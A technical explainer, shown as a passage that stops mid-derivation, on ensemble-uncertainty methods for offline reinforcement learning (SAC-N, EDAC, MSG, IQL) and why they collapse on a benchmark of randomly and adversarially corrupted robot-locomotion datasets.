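# Ensemble-Uncertainty Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning on Corrupted Data

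## Offline reinforcement learning and corrupted datasets

Offline reinforcement learning trains a program to make sequences of decisions from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. In ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error. Learning from existing logs is attractive where trial and error is dangerous or expensive, as in healthcare or driving. But logs contain errors because sensors fail, people enter wrong labels, and attackers may tamper with the file. Some of the methods that do best on clean logs train many neural networks side by side and avoid actions on which the networks disagree, but these methods often fail badly when part of the log is wrong. This is a little surprising, because they already track their own uncertainty and so might seem well placed to cope with unreliable data.

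### States, actions and values

At each time step the learner, or agent, observes a *state* $s$ (for a simulated robot, the angles and speeds of its joints) and chooses an *action* $a$ (the torques on those joints). The environment returns a *reward* $r$, a number that scores the step, and moves to the next state $s'$. Each record $(s, a, r, s')$ is a *transition*, and an offline dataset is a list of transitions. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

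The goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$. With the common choice $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

The *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$, or action value, is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$. No record in the dataset contains this number. A neural network has to learn it from its own estimates, one step at a time, by predicting the *Bellman target*

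$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Suppose a transition has reward 1, and the network values the dataset's two actions for the next state at 50 and 40. The target is $1 + 0.99 \times 50 = 50.5$. If the network's prediction for $Q(s,a)$ is 46, training moves it up towards 50.5. This step, called a *backup*, carries information about later rewards one step back in time. Many methods keep a separate policy network and replace the maximum with the value of the action that this policy would take at $s'$. The effect is much the same, because training pushes the policy towards highly valued actions.

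### Why a fixed dataset inflates values

Suppose $s'$ also has a third action that nobody ever took. Its true value is 30, but the network happens to output 80. The maximum selects this action, so the target becomes $1 + 0.99 \times 80 = 80.2$ instead of 50.5. The excess of 29.7 then enters the targets of earlier states that lead to $s'$, and about 27 points of it remain ten steps further back.

An action is *out-of-distribution* for a given state if the dataset rarely or never contains it for that state. The network has to extrapolate the values of such actions, and some of its estimates are too low and others too high. Taking the maximum favours the high ones, so errors that might have cancelled become a systematic upward bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximization selects the overestimates and bootstrapping (training estimates on other estimates)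 spreads them. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) also describes a feedback loop. Because neural networks are smooth, raising the value of one action tends to raise the values of nearby actions, so an overestimate can reinforce itself.

In online reinforcement learning, further interaction usually corrects an overestimated action value. The agent tries the action, receives less than it expected, and uses the new transition to lower the estimate. An offline agent collects no new transitions, so it can't correct its estimates this way.

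*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows this effect in several datasets from D4RL, the standard public collection for offline reinforcement learning. It compared recorded actions with the actions that maximize a learned Q-function. The recorded actions were on average 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum possible size. The maximizing actions were almost always at the edge of the permitted range, where there were no data to correct the network's estimates.

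A *Q-ensemble*, a set of Q-networks trained on the same dataset from different random starting weights, gives some warning of this. For an action in the dataset, the networks all fit similar targets, so their predictions are close. For an absent action, the data doesn't directly constrain their predictions, which can differ widely. Five networks might value the familiar action at 49, 50, 50, 50 and 51, and the unfamiliar one at 20, 45, 80, 95 and 110. The unfamiliar action has the higher mean, 70 against 50, but its standard deviation is 33 against 0.6. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean leaves 37 for the unfamiliar action and 49.4 for the familiar one, so the familiar action now scores higher. The standard deviation is the *ensemble disagreement*, and lowering the value estimates of uncertain actions in this way is *pessimism*.

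An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, checked the premise with ten networks on data from a simulated running robot and found that the networks disagreed more about random actions than about the actions of the policy that had collected the data. Their dataset was clean, though, and the argument depends on clean data because it requires the targets on which the networks agree to be roughly right.

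### Missing data and random outcomes

Ensemble disagreement measures *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from limited data and knowledge and shrinks as data is added. It does not measure *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcomes and remains however much data is collected. For example, if an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, every network in an ensemble will predict about 5 after training on 10,000 records of it. Their disagreement will be close to zero, even though each reward is still unpredictable. An action with a fixed reward will still produce disagreement if the dataset has no record of it.

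To represent random outcomes, a method has to predict the distribution of returns (discounted sums of rewards), not only their mean. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this with their method TRACER in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*. They state that they want to capture the inherent uncertainty in the returns.

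A corrupted transition does not fit well under either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, because the dataset has data at that point and the error does not come from randomness in the environment. If many accurate transitions surround it, it will look like noise, but if it has no close neighbors, every network in the ensemble may fit it and agree on a wrong value.

### From values to a policy

Once a method has a Q-function, it still needs a policy. When actions are continuous, such as torques, the program cannot list them all and pick the best.

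One solution is to compute the gradient of $Q(s,a)$ with respect to the action and adjust the policy so that its action moves in the direction that increases $Q$. The ensemble methods SAC-N, EDAC and MSG do this with a pessimistic value in place of the plain one. The policy can then reach actions better than any in the dataset, but it also depends on the shape of the Q-function where there are no data.

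*Weighted imitation* copies the dataset's actions instead, and copies the better ones harder. It trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log \pi(a\mid s)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $V(s)$ is an estimate of the value of the state, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the values count. At $\beta = 0$ this is plain copying, usually called behavior cloning. Here a bad Q-function can make the policy favour the wrong recorded actions, but it cannot send the policy off towards an action far from all of them.

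On clean data, that caution reduces performance. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, trained value functions first and then extracted policies from them in different ways, which isolates the effect of the extraction step. Following the Q-function's gradient, with an added term that keeps the policy near the data, matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. They give two reasons. Weighted imitation stays within the range of the recorded actions, while following the gradient can take the policy somewhat beyond it. A few transitions with very large weights can also dominate the imitation. They advise never using weighted imitation, but that advice is sound only when the Q-function is reliable enough to justify following its gradient.

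*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), the standard example of weighted imitation. IQL is designed so that training never evaluates an action outside the dataset. It learns $V(s)$ as an *expectile* of the values of recorded actions, which is an average that gives more weight to errors on one side. With $\tau = 0.7$, errors where $Q$ exceeds $V$ get a weight of 0.7, and errors where it falls short get 0.3. For the two recorded actions above, worth 50 and 40 and equally common, the mean is 45 and the expectile is 47. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the maximum, 50. With $\tau = 0.7$, the Bellman target is $r + \gamma V(s') = 1 + 0.99 \times 47 = 47.53$, and the phantom value of 80 does not affect it.

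Learning $V$ separately from $Q$ also prevents a single lucky outcome from making an action look good, because the Q-network averages over the next states that the action may lead to. IQL then extracts its policy by weighted imitation. With $\beta = 0.1$, the better action gets a weight of $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$ and the worse one $e^{-0.7} \approx 0.50$. In practice, IQL trains two Q-networks and uses the smaller of their values, so even this method contains a minimal ensemble. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) applies IQL to robots.

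### The corruption benchmark

Most experiments on these methods follow a design by Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*. They take a clean dataset, alter one element in some of its transitions, train on the result, and test the trained policy in the unaltered environment. The *corruption rate* is the share of transitions they alter, 0.3 in the main experiments. The *corruption scale* sets the size of the alteration and is normally 1.

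| Corruption | Random change at scale 1 | What goes wrong in a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Observation ($s$) | Each coordinate shifts by up to one standard deviation of that coordinate in the dataset | The target attaches to the wrong state |
| Action ($a$) | The same, for each coordinate of the action | The target attaches to the wrong action, and imitation copies that action |
| Reward ($r$) | A random number between −30 and 30 replaces the reward | The target itself shifts |
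| Dynamics ($s'$) | Each coordinate shifts by up to one standard deviation | The target uses the value of the wrong next state |

Rewards are corrupted more heavily because offline methods tend to tolerate small reward noise. In the running example, replacing the reward of 1 with −17 lowers IQL's target from 47.53 to 29.53. Observation and dynamics corruption are separate operations. The next state of one transition is normally the state of the following one, but the dataset stores it twice, and altering one copy doesn't change the other.

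Random corruption changes the data without regard to the effect on the learner. Adversarial corruption uses a Q-function pretrained on clean data to search, within the same bounds, for the state, action or next state with the lowest value. For rewards, it multiplies the original reward by minus the scale, so a scale of 1 flips the sign.

The data come from three simulated robots that learn to move forward: HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) supplies several datasets for each robot, and the benchmark mainly uses the one called "medium-replay". This dataset contains everything that soft actor-critic, an online learning algorithm, recorded while training from scratch to a medium level of skill, so it mixes clumsy and competent behaviour. Yang and colleagues chose it because they considered it closer to real conditions. But Fu and colleagues warned that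 benchmarks that rely on data from such training runs can give a misleading sense of progress. The corruption is also artificial, because it affects transitions independently, whereas a failing sensor would probably corrupt many consecutive records.

Results appear as *normalized scores*:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random policy's return}}.$$

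Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. If random behaviour earns 100 points and the expert earns 3,100, a policy that earns 1,300 scores 40. Scores below 0 and above 100 are possible. Each score in the benchmark averages four training runs from different random seeds, with ten test episodes per run. Because the test environment is clean, the score measures how well a method learns despite corrupted records, not how well the trained policy would cope with a faulty sensor at test time.

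The hardest version is *simultaneous corruption*, where all four elements suffer. The experimenter draws 30 percent of the transitions and corrupts their states, then makes a fresh draw of 30 percent for the actions, and again for the rewards and the next states. A transition escapes all four draws with probability $0.7^4 = 0.2401$. The share with at least one altered element is therefore

$$1 - 0.7^4 = 0.7599,$$

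or about 76 percent. Some 41 percent of transitions have exactly one altered element and 35 percent have two or more. The reward and the next state are both intact in only $0.7^2 = 49$ percent of cases, so about half of all Bellman targets contain a false ingredient.

The nominal rate understates the share of transitions that are damaged, so comparisons between papers need care. The 2023 benchmark tested its mixed version at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, which affect about 34 and 59 percent of transitions. Yang and colleagues, a separate team, raised the rate to 0.3 in the 2024 TRACER experiments. At that rate, a method that discarded every damaged transition would keep less than a quarter of the dataset, although 70 percent of the entries for each element are still correct.

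## How SAC-N, EDAC and MSG turn disagreement into pessimism

SAC-N, EDAC and MSG share a training loop. Each iteration draws a small batch of transitions from the dataset, moves each Q-network towards its Bellman target, and then adjusts the policy towards actions with a high pessimistic value. The methods differ in how they compute that value and in whether they use it in the targets, the policy update or both.

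### SAC-N: the lowest of N estimates

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the online algorithm whose training records make up the medium-replay datasets. It trains two Q-networks and uses the smaller of their values. An and colleagues created SAC-N by increasing the number of Q-networks from 2 to $N$ and keeping the rest of the algorithm. One training step of SAC-N runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from the dataset.
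2. For each next state $s'$, draw an action $a'$ from the current policy. The dataset need not contain this action.
3. Evaluate $a'$ with $N$ target networks, which are slow-moving copies of the Q-networks, and use the lowest value to form the target:

$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q'_j(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'\mid s')\right).$$

4. Move every Q-network towards this same number, by a gradient step on the squared error $(Q_i(s,a)-y)^2$.
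5. Draw a new action from the policy for each state $s$ in the batch, and adjust the policy to increase $\min_j Q_j(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$.
6. Move each target network slightly towards its Q-network.

The term with $\alpha$ comes from SAC and rewards the policy for staying random. The examples below leave it out.

For the five networks in the earlier example, the minimum is 49 for the familiar action and 20 for the unfamiliar one. If the policy picks the unfamiliar action at $s'$, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 20 = 20.8$, far below the inflated 80.2 that a single network produced. The policy update also uses the minimum, so it pushes the policy towards the familiar action.

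The minimum contains no explicit measure of uncertainty, but it behaves much like a *lower confidence bound* (LCB), the ensemble mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose the $N$ predictions are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their expected minimum is approximately

$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma,$$

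where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and $\pi$ is here the number 3.14, not the policy. For $N=10$ the fraction is 0.9405 and the multiplier is 1.56. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected minimum is therefore about 85 (the approximation gives 84.4 and an exact calculation 84.6).

The number of networks thus sets the strength of the pessimism, but increasing the pessimism this way takes a lot of computation. The multiplier is 0.60 for 2 networks, 1.56 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 3.03 for 500, so going from 10 networks to 500 does not quite double the penalty. The minimum also depends only on the network with the lowest estimate, a weakness that RIQL later addresses by using a quantile instead.

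Real Q-networks are not independent, since they train on the same data and targets. An and colleagues therefore also measured the penalty directly, as the ensemble mean minus the minimum, when they compared random actions with recorded ones. The penalty rose and fell with the standard deviation, and adding networks increased the penalty on random actions relative to recorded ones. On the Hopper "medium" dataset, which comes from a single half-trained policy, ordinary SAC with two networks had a normalized score of 0.8. SAC-N scored 100.3, but it used 500 networks.

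### EDAC: fewer networks with different slopes

An and colleagues traced this need for many networks to the slopes of the Q-functions. Suppose two networks both value a recorded action at 50, and the policy could shift to a slightly larger torque. If the larger torque raises one network's value by 3 and the other's by 2, the minimum is 52, and the policy moves away from the data. If it raises the first by 3 and lowers the second by 2, the minimum is 48, and the policy stays at the recorded action. The networks agree on that action's value in both cases, so the protection comes from their slopes pointing in different directions.

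With several action coordinates, the slope is a gradient, $g_j = \nabla_a Q_j(s,a)$. Consider an action at distance $k$ from the recorded one, in the direction of a unit vector $w$. If the networks agree at the recorded action and are roughly linear around it, the variance of their predictions at the new action is

$$k^2\, w^{\top}\,\mathrm{Var}_j(g_j)\, w.$$

Now scale all the gradients to length 1, and suppose that every pair has a cosine similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$ (a similarity of 1 means the same direction). An and colleagues proved that there is then some direction in which the variance is at most

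$$\frac{k^2\epsilon}{d}\cdot\frac{N-1}{N},$$

where $d$ is the number of action coordinates. When $\epsilon$ is small, the policy can leave the data in that direction and meet almost no penalty. The bound barely depends on $N$ itself, so extra networks with the same slopes contribute little. A very large ensemble helps mainly because its multiplier is higher and because some of its networks are likely to slope differently.

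EDAC, the ensemble-diversified actor-critic, makes the slopes differ on purpose. It keeps SAC-N's shared target and policy update and adds a term to the loss of the Q-networks:

$$\sum_{i}\bigl(Q_i(s,a)-y\bigr)^2+\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\langle g_i,g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}.$$

The second sum is the total cosine similarity between pairs of gradients at recorded actions, and $\eta$ sets its weight. Minimizing this sum makes the gradients point in more different directions. When $\eta=0$, EDAC is the same as SAC-N.

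Penalizing similar values instead of similar slopes works badly, though it seems simpler. An and colleagues tested a term that rewards variance in the predictions themselves, using data from an expert Walker2d policy. With a low weight, the Q-values exploded. With the highest weight, the standard deviation rose to 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, and the average value estimate fell to −929. EDAC's standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, so its networks still agreed where they had data. Its policy earned a return of 5,236, compared with 368 for the variance term.

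On Hopper, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks to reach its reported scores, while EDAC needed fewer than 50, although its final experiments used 50. On the "medium" dataset, EDAC used 1.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 5.1 for SAC-N, and took 31 seconds per 1,000 training steps instead of 44. EDAC's score on that dataset depended heavily on $\eta$. With 50 networks, it scored 7.3 at $\eta=0$, 101.6 at $\eta=1$ and 75.5 at $\eta=5$.

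SAC-N needs far fewer networks on the medium-replay datasets, where An and colleagues found that five or fewer were enough. They also found that SAC-N with 50 networks scored 100.9 on Hopper medium-replay without any diversity term. Data from a whole training run contains many different actions, which probably leaves fewer gaps for the policy to exploit. The corruption benchmark mainly uses these datasets, so a collapse there can't be blamed on a task the methods could barely handle without corruption.

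### MSG: a separate target for each network

In SAC-N and EDAC, all the networks learn from one pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argued that this distorts the uncertainty that the ensemble is supposed to measure. Their method, MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), gives each network a target built from its own estimate:

$$y_i = r+\gamma\, Q'_i(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

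Each network then takes a gradient step on $(Q_i(s,a)-y_i)^2$. No pessimism has entered so far. It comes in only when the policy is adjusted to increase the LCB

$$\operatorname{mean}_i Q_i(s,a)-\kappa\,\operatorname{std}_i Q_i(s,a),$$

where $\kappa$ is usually 4 or 8. With $\kappa=4$, the familiar action in the running example is worth $50-4\times0.63=47.5$ and the unfamiliar one $70-4\times33=-62$.

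This difference affects what a backup passes on. If the policy again picks the unfamiliar action at $s'$, all five networks under SAC-N learn a value of 20.8 for the recorded action at $s$, so they now agree about it. Under MSG, their targets are 20.8, 45.6, 80.2, 95.1 and 109.9. The networks still disagree at $s$ because the value of the recorded action depends on something unknown one step later. However, all five targets include the same reward, so an error in it would shift them together without widening their spread.

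Ghasemipour and colleagues made the argument precise for infinitely wide networks that differ only in their random starting weights. After training, some of the initial randomness survives wherever the data do not remove it. Let the vector $u$ hold these leftover errors, one for each next state in the dataset together with the policy's action there. A matrix $C$ describes how strongly fitting each recorded action changes the prediction at each of those points, and $B = I+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$ adds up the effect of repeated backups. The two ways of forming targets lead to the same average value before any penalty. They then subtract, respectively,

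$$\text{separate targets: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(Bu)^2\right]}\qquad\qquad \text{shared LCB targets: } B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[u^2\right]}.$$

With separate targets, the errors pass through the backups, where they can add up or cancel, before the standard deviation is taken, so the result can't be negative. With shared targets, the standard deviations are taken first and then multiplied by $B$, which may have negative entries because raising a neural network's prediction at one point can lower it at another.

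Shared targets can give the penalty the wrong sign or size. Suppose two unrelated errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2, and a row of $B$ weights them by 1 and −0.8. The separate-target penalty is $\sqrt{1^2+1.6^2}=1.89$. The shared-target penalty is $1-1.6=-0.6$, and subtracting it raises the estimate, so a value meant to be pessimistic becomes optimistic. If the second weight is +0.8, the separate-target penalty is still 1.89, but the shared-target penalty is 2.6, which is too pessimistic.

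Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small random problems with linear models and found at least one such accidental bonus in 221 of them. This shows that the fault can occur, but it is weak evidence of how often it does in a robot task, because the simulated rewards and states were pure noise. In another toy problem, where the policy had to cross a gap in the data, separate targets gave high uncertainty where the policy's path led into the gap. The versions with shared targets also produced reasonable lower bounds in that problem.

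The benchmark experiments are stronger evidence. Changing MSG to shared targets takes two lines of code. On the locomotion datasets with four networks, a shared minimum performed about as well as MSG, while a shared LCB did worse than a single network. With 64 networks, the shared minimum lost much of its performance on 7 of 12 datasets. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and receives a reward only at the goal, both shared versions failed completely. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) attributes the AntMaze failures to excessive pessimism rather than accidental optimism, though the formula allows for either.

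MSG is not always purely an ensemble method. Ghasemipour and colleagues added an optional term to the loss of each network,

$$\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q_i(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\,Q_i(s,a)\right),$$

which lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of recorded ones. They took the idea from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method that applies this kind of penalty without measuring uncertainty. They found that it could be necessary when the dataset covers only a narrow range of behaviour, or when small deviations have large consequences, as they do for Hopper and Walker2d. Ensemble disagreement alone was not a sufficient safeguard in those cases, even on clean data.

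### Results on clean data

These methods attracted attention in 2021 and 2022 because of their scores on D4RL. An and colleagues reported average scores over 18 locomotion datasets of 84.5 for SAC-N and 85.2 for EDAC, compared with 73.7 for CQL, the strongest earlier method in their comparison. Ghasemipour and colleagues reported that MSG with 64 networks scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two largest AntMaze datasets, where IQL had scored 39.6 and 47.5. MSG was only competitive on the locomotion datasets.

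In *CORL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) reimplemented many offline methods, including SAC-N and EDAC but not MSG, and ran them on the same datasets. The ensemble methods' final policies scored unevenly.

| Clean data | Behavior cloning | IQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 35.7 | 44.5 | 60.7 | 62.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 29.8 | 97.4 | 100.3 | 99.7 |
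| Walker2d medium-replay | 21.8 | 82.2 | 79.0 | 87.1 |
| Average of 9 locomotion datasets | 50.4 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 92.9 |
| Average of 6 AntMaze datasets | 17.2 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of 12 robot-hand datasets | 48.2 | 53.4 | 12.4 | 18.8 |

EDAC clearly leads on locomotion, but on medium-replay data its advantage over IQL is large only for HalfCheetah. SAC-N and EDAC, which both use shared targets, score zero in AntMaze, consistent with the MSG experiments. They also do worse than behavior cloning on the simulated robot hand.

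Some of the original scores also proved hard to reproduce. SAC-N reached only 40.8 on Hopper "medium" in the reimplementation, compared with the original 100.3. EDAC scored 5.1 on human demonstrations of a pen-turning task, where An and colleagues had reported 52.1 after stopping the training early. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many papers choose their settings by testing policies in the target environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid, and that papers differ in how much they do this. The scores therefore reflect tuning effort as well as the method.

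*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) soon showed that such results do not require a large ensemble. It introduced ReBRAC, which instead keeps the policy close to the data. In tests by Tarasov and colleagues, ReBRAC averaged 89.7 on locomotion and 78.4 on AntMaze.

### How researchers now assess ensembles

Ensembles are still commonly criticized for the computation they require. MSG with 64 networks trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried to reduce the computation with three designs in which the ensemble members share most of their weights, but all three were unreliable in AntMaze. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists heavy computation as a drawback of plain ensembles.

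Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make two further criticisms of SAC-N. The first is that ensembles often mix epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. With only a few records of a random outcome, one can't tell from the standard deviation whether the networks disagree because data are scarce or because the outcomes are noisy.

The other criticism is that SAC-N takes the minimum separately for each action. Suppose one network values two actions at 10 and 0, and a second values them at 0 and 10. SAC-N assigns 0 to both actions, a combination that neither network predicts. Yet a policy that picks each action half the time is worth 5 according to both networks. Chenreddy and Delage proved that, for a finite set of actions, SAC-N is equivalent to planning for the worst point in a box whose sides are the ranges of the ensemble's predictions. They replaced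 the box with tighter shapes that preserve the relations between actions, such as an ellipsoid that covers 90 percent of the predictions.

The benefit was largest with little data. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the ellipsoid scored 97 and SAC-N scored 69 with 1,000 transitions, compared with 104 and 98 with 100,000. On CartPole, a simpler balancing task, the difference with 1,000 transitions was only 3 points. All of these tasks have a short list of possible actions, unlike the robot tasks in the corruption benchmark, so the size of the gain may not carry over to that benchmark.

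Even with a sound measure of disagreement, a method must still set how much to penalize it. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) notes that a standard deviation of 0.5 can mean high uncertainty in one task and low uncertainty in another. UNIQ, a variant of IQL with a small ensemble, therefore divides disagreement by a typical prediction error on held-out transitions. Upadhyay also varied the penalty coefficient $\kappa$ and concluded that no single value suits every task. With $\kappa=1$, the method scored 77.4 on Walker2d medium and 13.7 on Hopper medium-replay. With no penalty in the targets, it scored 82.5 and 58.1, respectively. Because removing the penalty helped on both datasets, these results are stronger evidence that pessimism can be excessive than that each task needs a different amount. Each score comes from a single training run.

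## Why corrupted data breaks SAC-N, EDAC and MSG

Corruption can erase EDAC's advantage over behavior cloning. On clean medium-replay data, EDAC's average score over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper is about three times that of behavior cloning. When Yang and colleagues randomly corrupted 30 percent of transitions, one of four elements at a time, EDAC averaged 23.5 across the three robots and four elements, and behavior cloning averaged 23.7.

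Under random corruption, EDAC lost 68.5 percent of its clean score, MSG 61.5 percent and IQL 31.2 percent. Under adversarial corruption, they lost 71.2, 69.9 and 46.0 percent respectively. MSG averaged only 17.0 under random corruption, but it was already well behind EDAC on clean data, where, judging by these percentages, MSG averaged roughly 44 and EDAC 75.

### Which corruptions do the damage

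The averages hide large differences between the four elements. Each number below is the mean normalized score over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper.

| Corrupted element | Behavior cloning, random | IQL, random | EDAC, random | MSG, random | EDAC, adversarial | MSG, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 21.5 | 33.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| Action | 25.7 | 63.3 | 77.1 | 38.3 | 33.4 | 21.9 |
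| Reward | 23.8 | 59.1 | 15.2 | 20.3 | 39.6 | 26.6 |
| Dynamics | 23.8 | 18.6 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

With randomly corrupted actions, EDAC has the best score in the table, and on Hopper it reaches 100.8, about its clean level. With corrupted observations or next states, it does about as badly as a random policy. Behavior cloning only copies the recorded actions, so corrupting rewards or next states doesn't affect it, and on average it scores higher than EDAC under both kinds of corruption.

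EDAC and MSG also collapse on better data. Yang and colleagues repeated the random corruption on the "medium-expert" datasets, which mix expert and medium demonstrations in equal parts. Behavior cloning averaged 69.3, EDAC 19.4 and MSG 7.6. Even with corrupted actions, EDAC averaged 39.1, compared with 67.0 for behavior cloning, so its tolerance of corrupted actions depends on the dataset.

The collapse does not require a high corruption rate. Yang and colleagues varied the rate from 0 to 0.5 on Walker2d and found that EDAC and MSG were highly sensitive to corrupted observations, rewards and dynamics even at a rate of 0.1. EDAC scores zero on clean AntMaze data, so its zero scores in all 16 of their corrupted AntMaze settings don't show whether corruption affects it.

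Those experiments did not include SAC-N. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested it alongside EDAC and MSG in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, with ten networks per ensemble and ten random seeds. They corrupted only rewards and dynamics and reported raw returns instead of normalized scores.

| Corruption | HalfCheetah, SAC-N | HalfCheetah, EDAC | Walker2d, SAC-N | Walker2d, EDAC | Hopper, SAC-N | Hopper, EDAC |
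|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reward | 7,358 | 7,128 | −4 | −4 | 179 | 108 |
| Random dynamics | −66 | −12 | −3 | −4 | 4 | 6 |
| Adversarial reward | −56 | −127 | 10 | 61 | 112 | 29 |
| Adversarial dynamics | −247 | 374 | −5 | −5 | 4 | 6 |

SAC-N averages a return of 607 over the twelve settings, but nearly all of that comes from HalfCheetah with random rewards. The other eleven settings average −7. In the random dynamics tests on Walker2d and Hopper, Ye and colleagues altered only 10 percent of the next states, by at most half a standard deviation per coordinate, and both methods still failed completely.

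The HalfCheetah success should be compared with the other results carefully because the tests differed. HalfCheetah was tested on the medium dataset with 20 percent corruption, Hopper on medium-replay with 20 percent, and Walker2d on medium-replay with 30 percent. However, something about the robots themselves must also matter, because EDAC shows the same pattern in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, which used the same type of dataset and corruption rate for every robot. With random rewards, EDAC scored 38.6 on HalfCheetah, 4.3 on Walker2d and 2.6 on Hopper.

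### False rewards and next states in the targets

A corrupted reward or next state changes the Bellman target, and the squared loss gives large errors disproportionate influence. Suppose ten nearly identical transitions should all have a target of 50, but a corrupted reward lowers one target to 20. The prediction that minimizes the squared error is the mean, 47, although the median is still 50. Another action with a true value of 48 would then look better.

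Random reward corruption would do little harm if the dataset held many records of every state and action. The false rewards average zero, so at a corruption rate of 0.3 the average recorded reward would be 0.7 times the true one. This scaling doesn't change which policy is best. But the robots' states and actions are continuous, so hardly any pair occurs twice. The networks can only average over similar transitions, and a flexible network may fit individual false rewards instead.

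The same arithmetic helps explain why adversarial reward corruption hurts EDAC less than random corruption does. At scale 1, the adversary flips the sign of 30 percent of the rewards, which leaves an average of $0.7-0.3=0.4$ times the true reward. Each flip also moves a reward of 1 by only 2, whereas a random replacement moves it by about 15 on average. At scale 2, the average drops to $0.7-0.6=0.1$ times the true reward, and EDAC's score falls from 57.3 to −0.1 on Walker2d and from 21.2 to 1.2 on Hopper.

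The size of the individual errors also seems to matter. When Ye and colleagues multiplied 10 percent of Hopper's rewards by −5, the average reward was again 0.4 times its true value, but EDAC's return was only 29. Each altered reward had changed by six times its original value, compared with two times in the other team's experiment. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

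Errors from false next states are harder to average out. A walking robot occupies a narrow range of states, and randomly changing its joint angles and speeds will usually put it in a state from which it does worse. The errors would then mostly lower the targets instead of cancelling out. This is an inference from how the robots work, but it fits the very low scores under dynamics corruption.

Yang and colleagues found that dynamics corruption also makes extreme targets more common. They trained IQL for three million steps and then collected 2,048 of its targets. With corrupted next states, the distribution of targets had heavy tails, with many more extreme values than a normal distribution. They measured this by *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Higher kurtosis generally went with lower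 returns. Reward corruption barely changed the distribution, so heavy tails don't explain EDAC's failure with false rewards. SAC-N and EDAC might have even more extreme targets than IQL because they evaluate a newly drawn action at the false next state, but that is also an inference.

Bootstrapping spreads an error in a target to the values of earlier states. With $\gamma=0.99$, half of an error in one state's value remains 69 steps earlier. A bias $b$ that recurs in every target is much worse, since it shifts all the values by $b/(1-\gamma)=100b$.

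This spreading takes time, which may explain why EDAC and SAC-N first improved and then collapsed during training in some of Ye and colleagues' settings. Ye and colleagues tentatively suggest that the effect of corruption has to accumulate over many updates before it destroys the policy. Stopping training at the peak would help, but an offline learner can't find the peak because it can't test its policy.

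### A penalty at every backup

SAC-N and EDAC use the lowest of $N$ estimates in every target, so they subtract a penalty at every backup. If the networks keep disagreeing, these penalties add up. Suppose the reward is always $r$ and the ensemble's standard deviation is $\sigma$ in every state. Let $c$ be the number of standard deviations between the mean and the expected minimum. The learned value $V$ then settles where

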